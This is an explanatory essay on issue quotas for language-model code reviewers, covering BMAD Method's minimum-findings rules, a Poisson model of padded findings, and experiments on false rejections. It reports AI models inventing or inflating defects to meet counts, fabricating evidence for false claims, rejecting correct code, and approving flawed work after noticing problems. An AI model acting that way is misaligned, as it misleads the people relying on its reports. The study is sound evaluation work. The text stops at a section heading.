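# Issue Quotas for Language-Model Reviewers and the False Objections They Produce

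## What an issue quota is and why people write one

Programmers and writers increasingly ask a language model to check work by a person or another model before they rely on it. A model in this role is called a reviewer, or critic. Each problem it reports is a finding, which usually comes with a location, an explanation and a severity label (a grade such as low, medium, high or critical). An issue quota is an instruction that sets how many findings the reviewer must return, such as at least three, exactly five, or more than none. People write quotas because reviewers often approve work too easily. But whoever writes the quota picks the number before anyone knows how many problems the work has, and sometimes it has none.

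A one-line Python function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying its input by 9, dividing by 5 and adding 32. The function is correct. If a developer tells a reviewer to find at least three problems with it, the reviewer might report, as a high-severity problem, that the division drops the fraction when the input is a whole number. It might then report two medium-severity problems, that the numbers 9, 5 and 32 have no names and that the function accepts temperatures below absolute zero.

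The claim about division is false, because this kind of division in Python 3 keeps the fraction. It is an invented finding, meaning that the problem it describes does not exist in the work. The complaints about unnamed numbers and absolute zero are inflated findings, which present something real but trivial or out of scope as a defect that matters. Both kinds are called padding when the reviewer adds them to reach a required count. The reviewer should have returned an empty report, a review stating that no issues were found, but the instruction did not allow one.

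Recall, precision and false alarm rate measure how well a reviewer does. In a made-up batch of twenty short functions, ten are correct and ten contain one defect each. Without a quota, the reviewer returns eight findings, of which seven are real defects and one is a false objection to a correct function. Its recall, the share of defects that it reports, is seven in ten. Its precision, the share of its findings that are real defects, is seven in eight. If any finding counts as a rejection, its false alarm rate, the share of correct pieces of work that it rejects, is one in ten.

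If the quota is now three findings per function, the reviewer has to return at least sixty. Only ten defects exist, so precision cannot exceed ten in sixty, about 17%, however good the reviewer is. The false alarm rate rises to 100%. Recall may well rise too, perhaps to nine in ten, which is what the author of the quota wants. In general, if *n* pieces of work contain *D* defects in total and the quota is at least *k* findings per piece, the precision of a reviewer that meets the quota is at most *D*/(*kn*). This limit no longer constrains precision once every piece has at least *k* defects. A quota of three is harmless on code with five bugs, which may be why people who mostly review buggy code like quotas.

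### The forms a quota takes

The BMAD Method is an open-source set of agent workflows, written instructions that lead a language model through planning, coding and reviewing software. It has a large following, with about 55,500 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub and 18,200 installations of the review instructions alone, according to the directory entry for BMad Method's *bmad-code-review*. Its developers have given its reviewers several kinds of quota and have publicly explained why they wanted them.

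The simplest kind of issue quota is a minimum. In *BMAD code-review workflow needs findings validation step*, GitHub user alexeyv quoted the rule from the project's code-review workflow, which says "Find 3-10 specific issues in every review minimum". The ten looks like an upper limit, though the word "minimum" makes this unclear, and the check that alexeyv quoted alongside the rule tests only for the lower number. BMad Method's general-purpose reviewer, *Adversarial Review (General)*, has a higher minimum. It requires "at least ten issues to fix or improve" in any code change, specification or other document the user submits, regardless of its size.

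An exact count is stricter than a minimum because the reviewer can report neither fewer problems nor more. One experiment required model reviewers to report exactly three flaws. An instruction to report "up to five problems" sets a cap instead, which allows any number of findings from zero to five.

Some quotas are phrased as statements of fact. *Evidence Collector*, a prompt for an agent that tests websites, includes the claim that first implementations always have "3-5+ issues minimum" and that a result of zero issues is a red flag. Its report template repeats the number in the heading above the list of issues. A model that accepts the claim has reason to treat a clean result as its own mistake, even though the prompt doesn't order it to invent anything. The template also gives it numbered slots to fill.

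Other instructions name no number but ban approval, which in effect sets a minimum of one issue. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review* requires the reviewer to find issues and forbids "looks good". *Evidence Collector* has a similar rule. Its production-readiness field defaults to FAILED "unless overwhelming evidence otherwise", and any agent's claim of zero issues triggers an automatic fail.

The most forceful form of quota is a loop. In the code-review workflow, a check ran after the reviewer had listed its findings. If there were fewer than three, the workflow sent the reviewer a message saying it was "NOT LOOKING HARD ENOUGH" and had to find at least three more specific, actionable issues. Read literally, this instruction requires a reviewer with two real findings to report at least five.

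These instructions differ in what an honest reviewer can do when the work is sound. Under the rule documented in *Adversarial Review*, zero findings trigger a halt, and the reviewer must then "re-analyze or explain why". At least on paper, the reviewer can finish by explaining why there are no findings. The general reviewer's prompt calls an empty result "suspicious" but lets the reviewer ask the user for guidance. In the code-review workflow, as alexeyv quoted it, the reviewer could leave the loop only by producing more findings. BMAD users could therefore meet quotas of quite different strength under the name "adversarial review", and a claim that quotas help or harm ought to specify which wording it is about.

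### The argument from careless approval

People write these rules because language-model reviewers have approved flawed work. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one agent writes an application and another evaluates it. Without special instruction, Claude, the company's model, was a poor tester. It identified genuine problems, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. *Evidence Collector* makes the same complaint in the agent's backstory, which says that too many agents had claimed "zero issues found" about things that were plainly broken.

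BMAD's developers blame confirmation bias for reviews in which the reviewer skims the work, notices nothing wrong, and approves it. They say that requiring the reviewer to find problems prevents this, because it cannot approve the work until it has looked hard enough. They also expect the requirement to change the reviewer's question from "Is anything obviously broken?", which is easy to answer with no, to "What is missing here?" The reviewer then looks for absent error handling or tests, which it tends to overlook when reading the lines that are present. They expect findings to become more specific too, with a line number and a named fault instead of a vague worry.

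What programmers know about human review supports part of this. *What Is Code Review For?* argues from inattentional blindness, the failure to perceive what one is not attending to, that people cannot reliably find bugs they are not looking for. It adds that people lose concentration after about 400 lines. It is unclear how much of this applies to a language model. A longer version of the BMad Method documentation lists deference to senior colleagues and the pressure of other work among the causes of weak reviews, but a model has no other work waiting. The point about attention applies better, since naming a kind of fault in a prompt plausibly makes a model more likely to report it.

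BMAD's evidence is a pair of sample reviews of a login feature. The ordinary review approves it in a sentence or two. The adversarial review lists missing limits on failed logins, a session token that malicious scripts could steal, and other faults. It has five findings in the short version of the page and eight in the long one. (The long version gives a count of four high-severity findings but labels only three.) The reviews are illustrations, with no log of an actual run behind them. Because the sample code has serious defects, they can show at best that demanding findings raises recall. They don't measure the false alarm rate, which would require a login feature with nothing wrong.

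Rajasekaran's observation is stronger evidence of careless approval, but it supports a quota less strongly than it first appears to. Claude had found the problems but then wrongly decided they did not matter. A minimum count would have forced it to list them without giving it a better standard for judging them. Rajasekaran's remedy was to adjust the evaluator's prompt repeatedly, with worked examples and a pass mark for each of several criteria, such as whether the features work from end to end.

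According to PhotoStructure's *Most AI code reviews are noise. Here's how to fix that*, asking for a review without careful directions produces one of two extremes, a worthless "looks good to me" or an overwhelming amount of noise. If that is right, a quota discourages empty approval but does nothing to reduce the noise, and may well add to it. It also means that a trivial finding in a review is not enough to prove that a quota caused it.

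An issue quota is probably attractive because software can check a number. One line of code can compare the number of reported issues with a quota of three, but no simple test can show how closely a reviewer examined the code, so the count serves as a proxy for the reviewer's effort.

The long version of the documentation also uses the count to grade the reviewer. It treats three to eight real issues per review as healthy, and a run of reviews with none or one as a warning sign that the reviewer isn't thorough enough. But the count depends as much on the work as on the reviewer, so a team that writes careful code would see the same warning sign.

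### BMAD's own warning and a user's complaint

BMAD's developers knew the rule would produce false findings. Their page on adversarial review warns, under the heading "Human Filtering Required", that a model instructed to find problems will find them "even when they don't exist". It tells users to expect nitpicks, misunderstandings of intent and hallucinations, and to decide for themselves which findings are real.

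The long version gives examples of invented and inflated findings. In the invented ones, both labeled HIGH, the reviewer reports missing error handling for a database connection, although another layer of the program already handles those errors, and a function's failure to validate an email address that an earlier step has validated. In the inflated ones, both labeled MEDIUM, the reviewer objects to the variable name "usr" and proposes adding caching to a program that is already fast enough.

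Another example on the same page seems to contain unintended padding. It lists eight findings about a short function that creates a user account. The function is certainly bad, since it stores passwords in plain text. One finding, rated HIGH, is that the function has no authentication check, so anyone can call it. The corrected version, labeled "production-ready", has no authentication check either. If the function is for people signing up, it shouldn't have one, because they don't have an account to log in with yet. In that case, the missing check was not a defect. The last finding, rated LOW, is that the response contains only the user's ID and "might want user object". The corrected version also returns the email address and name, though nothing in the example requires them.

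The complaint from alexeyv is about a real review. BMAD divides work into small units of development called "stories", and each story has a list of the files it changed. When the workflow reviewed Story 2.1, it reported that the list was incomplete because it omitted sprint-status.yaml. That file records progress and every story changes it, so listing it each time would add no information. The finding is inflated by the definitions above, because the file had changed and was missing from the list. alexeyv called the finding "garbage" and attributed it to the workflow looking for enough problems to reach the minimum.

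The attribution is plausible, but one review cannot establish it. A reviewer with no quota might have flagged the same file, and alexeyv did not report a second run without the rule. The complaint still carries weight because alexeyv works on the project. BMad Method's *BMAD-METHOD v6.1.0* credits the same account with most of that release's changes. In the complaint, alexeyv calls the adversarial posture valuable for catching real issues and proposes a step that discards the worthless findings before anyone sees them.

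The complaint is undated, but it includes a file path that begins with a folder named ".bmad". BMad Method's *Changelog* shows that this became the default folder name on November 9, 2025, and that the developers changed it to "_bmad" on December 16. The quoted rule therefore probably comes from a version released in those five weeks, although alexeyv could have complained later while still using an older installation.

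The developers began to remove the quotas in March 2026. BMad Method's *BMAD-METHOD v6.0.4*, from about the start of that month, records that they removed a zero-findings halt from a reviewer that looks for unhandled edge cases because the halt "was pressuring the LLM to hallucinate findings when none legitimately exist". In the middle of the month, version 6.1.0 removed the minimum issue count, which the developers blamed in the release notes for "endless review cycles". The developers had argued for the rule and came to regard it as harmful, but they published no counts of false findings before and after the changes, so their explanations don't show how often it did harm. BMad Method's *Review a Change* describes how later versions verify each finding before presenting it. In a copy from May 2026, however, the general-purpose reviewer still required at least ten issues.

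## How a required count turns into padding

BMAD's developers did not publish counts of false findings, but arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many a quota should produce. The number depends heavily on the quality of the code, since a minimum of three issues adds little padding to a review of bad code but makes a review of good code almost entirely padding.

### Expected padding

Suppose a team's files have *d* defects each on average, and the reviewer catches each defect with probability *r*, its recall. It then makes *m* = *rd* real findings per file on average, with more in some files and fewer in others. Statisticians often model this kind of variation with the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of each possible count when an event has many independent chances to happen and each chance is small, as when any line of a file might contain a defect. The average is the only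 input. If *X* is the number of real findings in a file, then

*P*(*X* = *x*) = *e*⁻ᵐ *m*ˣ / *x*!

where *e* is about 2.718 and *x*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *x* (with 0! equal to 1).

Under a quota of at least *k* findings, a reviewer with *x* real ones has to add *k* − *x* more if *x* is below *k*, and none otherwise. Multiplying each shortfall by its probability and adding up gives the expected padding per file:

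expected padding = Σ (*k* − *x*) *P*(*X* = *x*), for *x* = 0, 1, …, *k* − 1

For a quota of three, this works out to *e*⁻ᵐ(3 + 2*m* + *m*²/2).

The formula assumes that the reviewer always meets the quota and that all its false findings are padding. In practice, the reviewer sometimes falls short of the quota, so the formula overestimates padding. The formula also leaves out false findings that the reviewer would have made without a quota.

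If good code has half a defect per file on average and the reviewer has a recall of 0.6, the expected number of real findings per file, *m*, is 0.3. In 74% of files the reviewer finds nothing real and has to come up with three findings. In 22% it finds one defect and needs two more findings, and in 3% it finds two and needs one more. This averages 2.70 padded findings per file and 0.30 real ones, so only 10% of the findings are real. With a minimum of ten, like the one in BMAD's general-purpose reviewer, there would be 9.7 padded findings per file, and about 3% of all findings would be real.

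In bad code with five defects per file and the same recall, padding falls to 0.67 findings per file, and 82% of the findings are real. The reviewer finds an average of three defects per file, which matches the quota, but it still pads because it finds fewer than three in 42% of the files.

Real defects probably cluster more than in a Poisson distribution, because one rushed file can have many and a carefully written one none. This clustering increases padding. If half the files average ten defects and the other half have none, the overall average is five, but expected padding rises from 0.67 to 1.54 per file because every defect-free file gets three false findings. A team that knows only its average defect count will therefore tend to underestimate the padding.

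### When the trade still pays

People who write quotas expect the reviewer to look harder and find more. Suppose the quota does raise recall from 0.6 to 0.9 on the good code. The reviewer then reports 0.45 real defects per file instead of 0.30, a gain of 0.15. The other 2.55 findings per file are padding, so the team gets 17 false findings for each extra defect the reviewer catches.

That can still be worth it. Let *V* be the value of catching one more defect and *c* the cost of dismissing one false finding. If Δ*r* is the rise in recall, the quota brings in *d*Δ*r* extra real findings per file, and it pays when

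*V* × *d*Δ*r* > *c* × expected padding

or, put differently, when *V*/*c* is greater than the number of padded findings per extra real one. On the good code that number is 17. If a programmer needs five minutes to dismiss a false finding, an extra caught defect has to be worth more than 85 minutes of work. Plenty of bugs cost more than that once customers are using the software, and a security hole can cost vastly more, so a quota isn't always foolish even on good code.

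On the bad code, the same rise in recall brings 1.5 extra real findings per file and only 0.25 padded ones. The quota then helps overall if catching a defect is worth even a sixth as much as avoiding a dismissal. This threshold climbs quickly as defects become rare. At one defect per ten files, catching a defect must be worth 97 times as much as avoiding a dismissal.

The condition assumes that the reader throws out all the false findings and none of the real ones. A reader who has just dismissed a dozen bad findings may not consider the next one carefully. On the good code, a reader who wrongly discards a third of the 0.45 real findings keeps 0.30, the same number the reviewer would have delivered with no quota and no padding.

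Before a team accepts 17 false findings per defect, it should also compare the quota with running the ordinary review twice, because a single review with no quota is a rather easy alternative to beat. If the reviewer misses defects at random, the second run would raise recall from 0.6 to 0.84 without requiring any padding. The real gain would be smaller, since a model's misses are surely not entirely random.

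### What models do with a minimum they cannot meet

These examples assume that a quota improves recall and that the reviewer always obeys it. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) measured both recall and obedience in a related task, extracting items from documents. They gave eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 558 documents, including emails, receipts and job ads, and asked for a list of every item of a given kind. They knew how many such items each document contained. In some runs, the schema (a formal description of the output format) set a minimum length for the list.

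In one example, an email contained a single request, for an estimate of how the recipient's time was divided. The schema required at least three requests. Qwen3.5-9B returned the real one, a sentence explaining that the accountants know the figure will be a guess, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

When documents had fewer items than the minimum, the models listed too many entries in 55.4% of cases, compared with their ordinary error rate of 34.5% with no minimum. The rate was 90.1% when the software enforced the minimum by preventing the model from ending the list early. On documents that already had enough items, a minimum did not lengthen the lists. This agrees with the formula, in which padding appears only where there is a shortfall.

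The models only partly complied, though. Raising a stated but unenforced minimum from three to five added 0.61 entries per list, or about 0.3 for each added slot. If a reviewer filled the same fraction of its missing slots, padding on the good code would be about 0.8 findings per file instead of 2.70, and 27% of the findings would be real. The 2.70 figure is a better guide to a workflow that automatically rejects short lists.

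The unenforced minimum did not improve recall. The models missed 18.2% of true items with it and 17.0% without it. If reviewers behaved the same way, a quota would produce only padding, and no value of *V* could justify it. Enforcing the minimum did raise recall across all the documents, from 0.83 to 0.91. Reviewers may gain more than these models did, because finding a bug can take real searching, while a request in a short email is in plain view. This is a guess, and measuring it would require a set of code with known defects.

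Most of the surplus entries were real text of the wrong kind, like the sign-off. Under the unenforced minimum, an automatic matcher put 63% of the surplus in this group and classed about 30% as invented. These extraction results suggest that padding in a code review would be mostly inflated findings, such as the complaint about unnamed numbers in the temperature function, with a smaller share of inventions. The finding about the status file that alexeyv complained of is consistent with this.

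The assumption that a reviewer makes no other false findings fails even without a quota, although the rate of false findings can be low. For most systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged fewer than 9% of the flags raised on clean astrophysics papers to be clearly false.

### Why repeated rounds make the ratio worse

Many teams run a review, fix what it finds and run it again. Each round leaves fewer defects for the next, but the quota stays the same. The table starts from the bad code, with five defects per file, and applies a quota of three in every round. It assumes that recall stays at 0.6, the team fixes every real finding and the fixes introduce no new defects.

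| Round | Defects per file at the start | Real findings | Padded findings | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 82% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.84 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 2.52 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 2.81 | 6% |

A team pleased with the first round could easily keep the quota for the fourth, when the review has nearly 15 padded findings for each real one. The actual decline is probably steeper, because the reviewer has already missed the defects remaining in round four three times, so its recall on them is likely below 0.6.

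The developers of two open-source Linux storage projects saw a similar pattern without any quota. In early 2026 they had Claude Opus 4.6 review about 100,000 lines of C code, fixed the problems, and ran the review again. The model seemed to stop after a certain number of issues in each run, then produce a new set in the next. The runs reported 235 issues in total. By the last run, the model was finding almost no new real issues, and the false and nitpicky ones seemed to outnumber them. The developers gave no figures for individual rounds, so their account supports the trend in the table but not its numbers. They found the pattern understandable because they had seen human reviewers do the same with code that had no glaring problems.

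Their prompts set no minimum, so the share of real findings in their reviews fell because there were fewer defects left to find. A quota would have made the problem worse by keeping the lists from getting shorter.

However, a poor final round does not show that the code is sound. The same developers tested the model on two security flaws they already knew about, both missing permission checks that two human reviewers had overlooked. Two general reviews missed both flaws. When the developers told the model to focus on security in a third run, it found them. This was a single trial, and results varied from run to run, but here changing the reviewer's focus helped where repeating the general review had not. Requiring more issues would have given the model a much vaguer instruction than asking it to focus on security.

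The same effect appears wherever real failures become rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), about automated checks on the education company MagicSchool's AI, warns that even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real failures. If one output in a thousand is bad, a 1% rate gives about ten false alarms for every real problem. A reviewer that must report at least one problem in every output has a false-positive rate of 100%, which gives about a thousand false alarms for every real problem.

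A required count can also make reviews endless. If a team repeats the review until the reviewer finds nothing, and the reviewer must always find something, the team will never stop. This is probably what BMAD's developers meant when they blamed the minimum for "endless review cycles". *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* (2026) cautions that even without a required count, an adversarial reviewer with no limit will keep producing findings, because that is its job, and that the findings eventually concern the review process more than the product. Anthropic gives a similar warning about reviewers asked to find gaps. These are practitioners' observations, unsupported by measurements.

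### The request takes the defects for granted

A reviewer with one real finding could report it and say there were no others, even when a quota requires more. Experiments suggest several reasons why models often pad the list instead. None of the experiments below asked for a minimum number of problems in sound work, so applying their results to issue quotas takes some inference.

One likely reason is that the request assumes there are defects. "Find at least three problems" makes sense only if there are three problems to find. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) used a prompt with a similar assumption, which gave the model a Python function and stated, "It contains a bug." The aim was to test whether models could identify and explain a bug, and to avoid trivial answers that there were no errors. The statement was true in that experiment, but a developer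 who copied the prompt for everyday use would often be telling the model something false.

Models are not very good at resisting false presuppositions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five increasingly insistent requests. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. In the mildest request, the user asks whether the claim is true. In the second, the user has heard that it is, and in the third, the user presents it as widely accepted. In the fourth, the user asks for help with an article confirming it, and in the fifth, the user demands a comprehensive report confirming it. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with reasoning (the text a model writes for itself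 before answering) turned up and with it turned down or off. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the six, also judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, and its judgments matched human annotators' well.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11%, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% at the strongest level. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning rejected 84% of false claims when the request was neutral but only 59% when the user demanded a report.

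Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before agreeing. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly always where the user had asked for an article or a report. An issue quota resembles those requests because it also requires writing that can be honest only if the underlying assumption is true. However, the strongest requests differ from the neutral ones both in what they assume and in what the model has to write, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm comes from the assumption alone.

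One experiment suggests that telling a model that errors exist may have little effect by itself. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English. One prompt asked whether the passage had any grammatical errors, and another said that it had some and asked the model to list them. Only two of the six models reported significantly more errors when told that errors existed, each by about 0.6 per passage. However, every passage had at least three errors, so the experiment didn't test how the models would treat a correct passage.

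### An expectation of faults, without a number

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested models on sound work in *The Memory Trap* and found a large effect. They studied agents that carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next. In the first conversation, a user described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a failed exam or a report that someone had approved without checking, and was frustrated that they had been reassured instead of corrected. The model then wrote a note about the user. In a new conversation with that note loaded, the user presented an argument as their own and asked for a brief comment.

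The 40 arguments in this test were sound. Two models had classified each of them several times and found no fallacy in any, while the same check flagged at least 36 of 40 arguments known to be fallacious. Without the note, the Claude models asserted a flaw in at most 4% of the sound arguments. With it, the rate rose to 46% for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5, 61% for Opus 4.7 and 65% for Sonnet 5. The judge, itself a Claude model, counted only definite claims that the reasoning was flawed, not expressions of doubt. Under the same procedure, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rose only slightly.

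The notes also made all five Claude models in the study grade strong mathematical proofs more harshly. Ninety-two percent of the notes included an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, which turned a complaint about one past incident into a standing instruction to be critical.

No one asked these models for a specific number of flaws, so the experiment measured how much an expectation of criticism can raise false alarms. The additional effect of a quota remains unmeasured. The experiment is still closely relevant to some prompts that contain quotas. The backstory in *Evidence Collector*, which includes a complaint about careless earlier agents, is much like the users' stories in this study. If that backstory affects a reviewer in the same way, deleting the number from the prompt would not be enough to stop the false findings.

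### The number becomes the task

A more direct explanation is that models told to return three findings follow the instruction. Yang told models that a passage contained exactly two more errors than it did, or two fewer. The stated numbers differed by four, and the counts reported by the four GPT and Claude models differed by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82 to 94% of that gap. When the stated number was too high, these models reported exactly that number in 93 to 100% of cases. The stated number hardly affected the counts from the two Gemini models, but they tended to report too few errors under every prompt, so this may not reflect good judgment about the number.

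One passage in the experiment had four real errors. When GPT-4o was asked whether there were any, it reported one, the word "theirselves". When it was told there were six, it reported the same error and padded the list to six with five false ones. Four were about nonexistent spaces before punctuation, and one was about an article that the sentence did not need. It still missed the other three real errors.

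A stated count can also shorten a list, even when the count is too high. With no number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many per passage. When Yang told it there were two more errors than there were, it listed exactly that many. These prompts stated an exact count, and an "at least" might not have had this effect. Still, Barali and Paudel found that models also treated a minimum in a schema partly as a target. When the models could see the minimum, the share of lists with exactly that many items rose from 5.6% to 35.5%. A reviewer that lists ten trivial complaints by default might conceivably list fewer under a quota of three, but a cap would be a safer way to get that result.

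Yang's experiment cannot show whether the models were obeying an instruction, copying a number or anchoring (starting from a given number and adjusting too little). Barali and Paudel come closer to separating these explanations. When the schema gave the same numbers as a maximum, 35.7% of lists had too many entries, barely more than the 34.5% without any number. So a three in the schema did not cause the padding by itself. The models added entries when the three was a minimum, and most of them shortened their lists again when another line said fewer items were fine. This is good evidence for instruction-following, at least in extraction.

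A failure to notice the shortfall doesn't seem to cause the padding. Barali and Paudel also ran Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning turned on, and padding became more common. A search for typical phrases found mentions of the shortage in the reasoning for 88 to 89% of the padded answers. The search was crude and covered one fairly small model, but if stronger reviewers behave the same way, telling them to think carefully about whether the defects are real may not help much while the quota remains.

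It is less clear how models come to give the count so much weight. Some benchmarks reward meeting a count, including IFEval, a common test of instruction-following with tasks such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. *HALoGEN* (2025) includes a test in which the prompt asks for more items than exist, such as too many US states beginning with a given letter, and the model should point out the mistake. An issue quota on sound code looks like an IFEval task, but it also asks for more items than exist. Training for obedience plausibly teaches models to treat the quota like an IFEval task, but none of these studies varied a model's training to find out.

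### No permitted answer means "none"

Sometimes the model has no acceptable way to report a shortfall. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked models how people were reacting to a social media post that had thousands of likes but no visible replies, so there was nothing to base an answer on. When GPT-5.5 could answer in ordinary prose, it invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a sample reaction, it invented them in all 40. When the same form allowed "insufficient evidence", it never invented anything.

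The input and the question were the same each time, so the results directly measure the effect of the output format. The effect varied greatly by model. All nine open-weight models gave false answers on the form every time, and mostly did so even when it included an "insufficient evidence" option. Claude Haiku 4.5 always refused to fill it in, Opus 4.8 usually refused, and Sonnet 4.6 made up an answer in 90% of trials. Refusing was honest, but software that expects a completed form would have treated it as a malfunction.

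Unlike this form, a review form takes its findings as free text, which may let a model answer honestly even when an entry is required. In a second test, Usman asked GPT-5.5 about customer calls that no one had transcribed. The model invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed set of labels, in 20 of 20 cases. When a list of complaints had a minimum length, it made up entries in only 3 of 20, and it never invented a quotation, writing instead that none was available. A reviewer facing a quota could likewise write "no third issue found" as its third finding, although it might then have to label that finding low, medium, high or critical. Usman expects code review to show the same failures as these forms but has not tested it.

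A workflow can also reject an honest answer after the reviewer has given it. BMAD's old loop sent a reviewer back for more if it had fewer than three findings. Barali and Paudel did much the same in their extraction task. When a model returned fewer entries than the schema's minimum, they sent the reply back once with the error message. Before the message, 10% of the short lists from Qwen3.5-9B had more entries than the document had true items. Afterward, 69% did. For Kimi K3, a much larger model, the share rose from 14% to 78%.

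## What experiments show about reviewers and correct work

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested an issue quota directly. A direct test would give reviewers work known to be correct, vary the number of problems they had to report, and count the false ones. The nearest studies each have only part of that design. Yang varied the required number, but every passage contained errors. Liang and colleagues used sound arguments but never asked for a particular number of flaws. Barali and Paudel set minimums that some documents could not meet, but their models were extracting items rather than judging work.

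Other experiments come closer to ordinary code review. Two of them measured how often reviewers reject correct code and found very different results, but neither used a quota. The only test that required reviewers to report a set number of flaws included no correct work.

### A test that required exactly three flaws

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) wanted more reliable answers from GPT-5 on industrial tasks. They asked it for a three-sprint plan to build a system that collects and stores sensor readings (a sprint is a short, fixed period of development work). Then they told it to act as a "pedantic quality auditor" and identify exactly three potential inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements in its draft. In a final request, they told it to correct all three.

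They fixed the number to stop the model from returning an empty critique. BMAD's developers gave much the same reason for their quotas. The fixed number seemed to work, as GPT-5 judged the revised plan better than the first draft in each of ten runs.

This is weak evidence for a quota, though. All ten runs used the same request, and the model that wrote the plans also judged them. The judging prompt labeled the draft "control" and the revision "method", which could bias the judge toward the revision. Freeman and colleagues tried four other techniques in the same batch, such as adding a glossary. Across all five techniques, the judge preferred the altered answer in 44 of 50 comparisons and the plain one only once, so it would probably have favored almost any revision.

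Freeman and colleagues also did not test the model criticizing its draft without a required number of issues, so the improvement could have come from the criticism, the extra round of writing, or the number. They concede that the model may have named three stylistic issues instead of three substantive ones, and that counting verdicts cannot show whether it did.

A bigger problem is that a project plan cannot be correct in the way a function can, because something is always missing from it and vague statements are easy to find. The model could probably name three things worth improving in every draft. If so, the quota never forced it to pad its list.

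The auditor role also makes the result harder to interpret, because even a careful test of the prompt would not show whether the number or the role changed the findings. The same is true of BMad Method, which demands findings and gives the reviewer a cynical role that assumes problems exist.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, describe a model that correctly chose "field" when asked where one can find a snake in tall grass. When the researchers told it to find problems with its answer and then improve it, the model switched to "tropical forest" on the grounds that snakes also live in forests. When they asked it to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

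A request to find problems implies that at least one exists, so it works somewhat like a quota of one. Liu and colleagues report that such prompts lowered accuracy, but they tested models from 2023 and 2024, mostly on quiz questions and math problems. In the snake example, the two versions also differed in the last request, since only one told the model to "improve" its answer.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

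Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ran a better-controlled experiment on correct code. They took more than 700 programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. For each task they had a written description, a correct program and a buggy version. This let them measure both the false alarm rate and the share of buggy programs that a reviewer wrongly accepted. The five models they tested as reviewers saw only the description and the code and could not run anything.

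Jin and Chen wrote three prompts. In the shortest, they asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. In another, they also asked for a brief explanation. In the longest, they asked for a verdict and then, if it was no, for both an explanation that pointed to particular lines and a corrected program. The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions.

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
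|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o changed the most. With the shortest prompt it accepted only four buggy programs and rejected 43 correct ones, while with the longest it accepted no buggy programs and rejected 120 correct ones. It therefore rejected about 19 more correct programs for each additional buggy one it caught, in a sample where half the programs were buggy. If only one program in ten had a bug, the same rates would mean about 173 more correct programs rejected for each additional buggy one caught.

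The longest prompt asked for the verdict first, and a yes ended the task. Approving the code was therefore allowed and took less work than rejecting it. If the models answered in the requested order, writing the explanation could not have led them to reject the code, because they had already given their verdict. Mentioning reasons and a fix in the prompt seems to have been enough to make rejection more likely.

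Some of GPT-4o's answers fit this reading. Jin and Chen had another instance of GPT-4o compare the verdicts with the explanations, and it found 61 contradictions. In 93% of them, the model had rejected the code and then written an explanation that supported accepting it.

The prompts affected the models differently. When asked for an explanation but not a fix, Mistral rejected correct code less often on all three collections and accepted buggy code more often on two of them. Asking for an explanation made little difference to Gemini. Llama rejected correct code far more often when it had to explain itself, but somewhat less often when it also had to supply a fix.

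The false alarm rate rose from the shortest prompt to the longest for all five models on all three collections, but the rise is less certain for Gemini. Jin and Chen also report rates for the longest prompt in a later experiment, on a filter that tests the model's proposed fix, and the rates before filtering differ from the earlier ones. In that experiment, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 34.1% earlier, and its rate on all three collections was lower than with the yes-or-no question. The other four models still showed a rise.

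Even when asked only a yes-or-no question, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in every collection. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable. As Jin and Chen note, a description can allow several behaviors when the reference program implements only one. Rejection rates were highest on MBPP, where the description is often a single sentence.

The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) is an earlier paper, and its first research question is worded identically. It is probably an earlier stage of the same project, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

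All of these prompts let the reviewer approve the code in one word, so none of them was a quota. The rates in the table show that a prompt can sharply raise false alarms even when it allows approval, but they don't measure how much padding a quota produces.

### What the false rejections claimed

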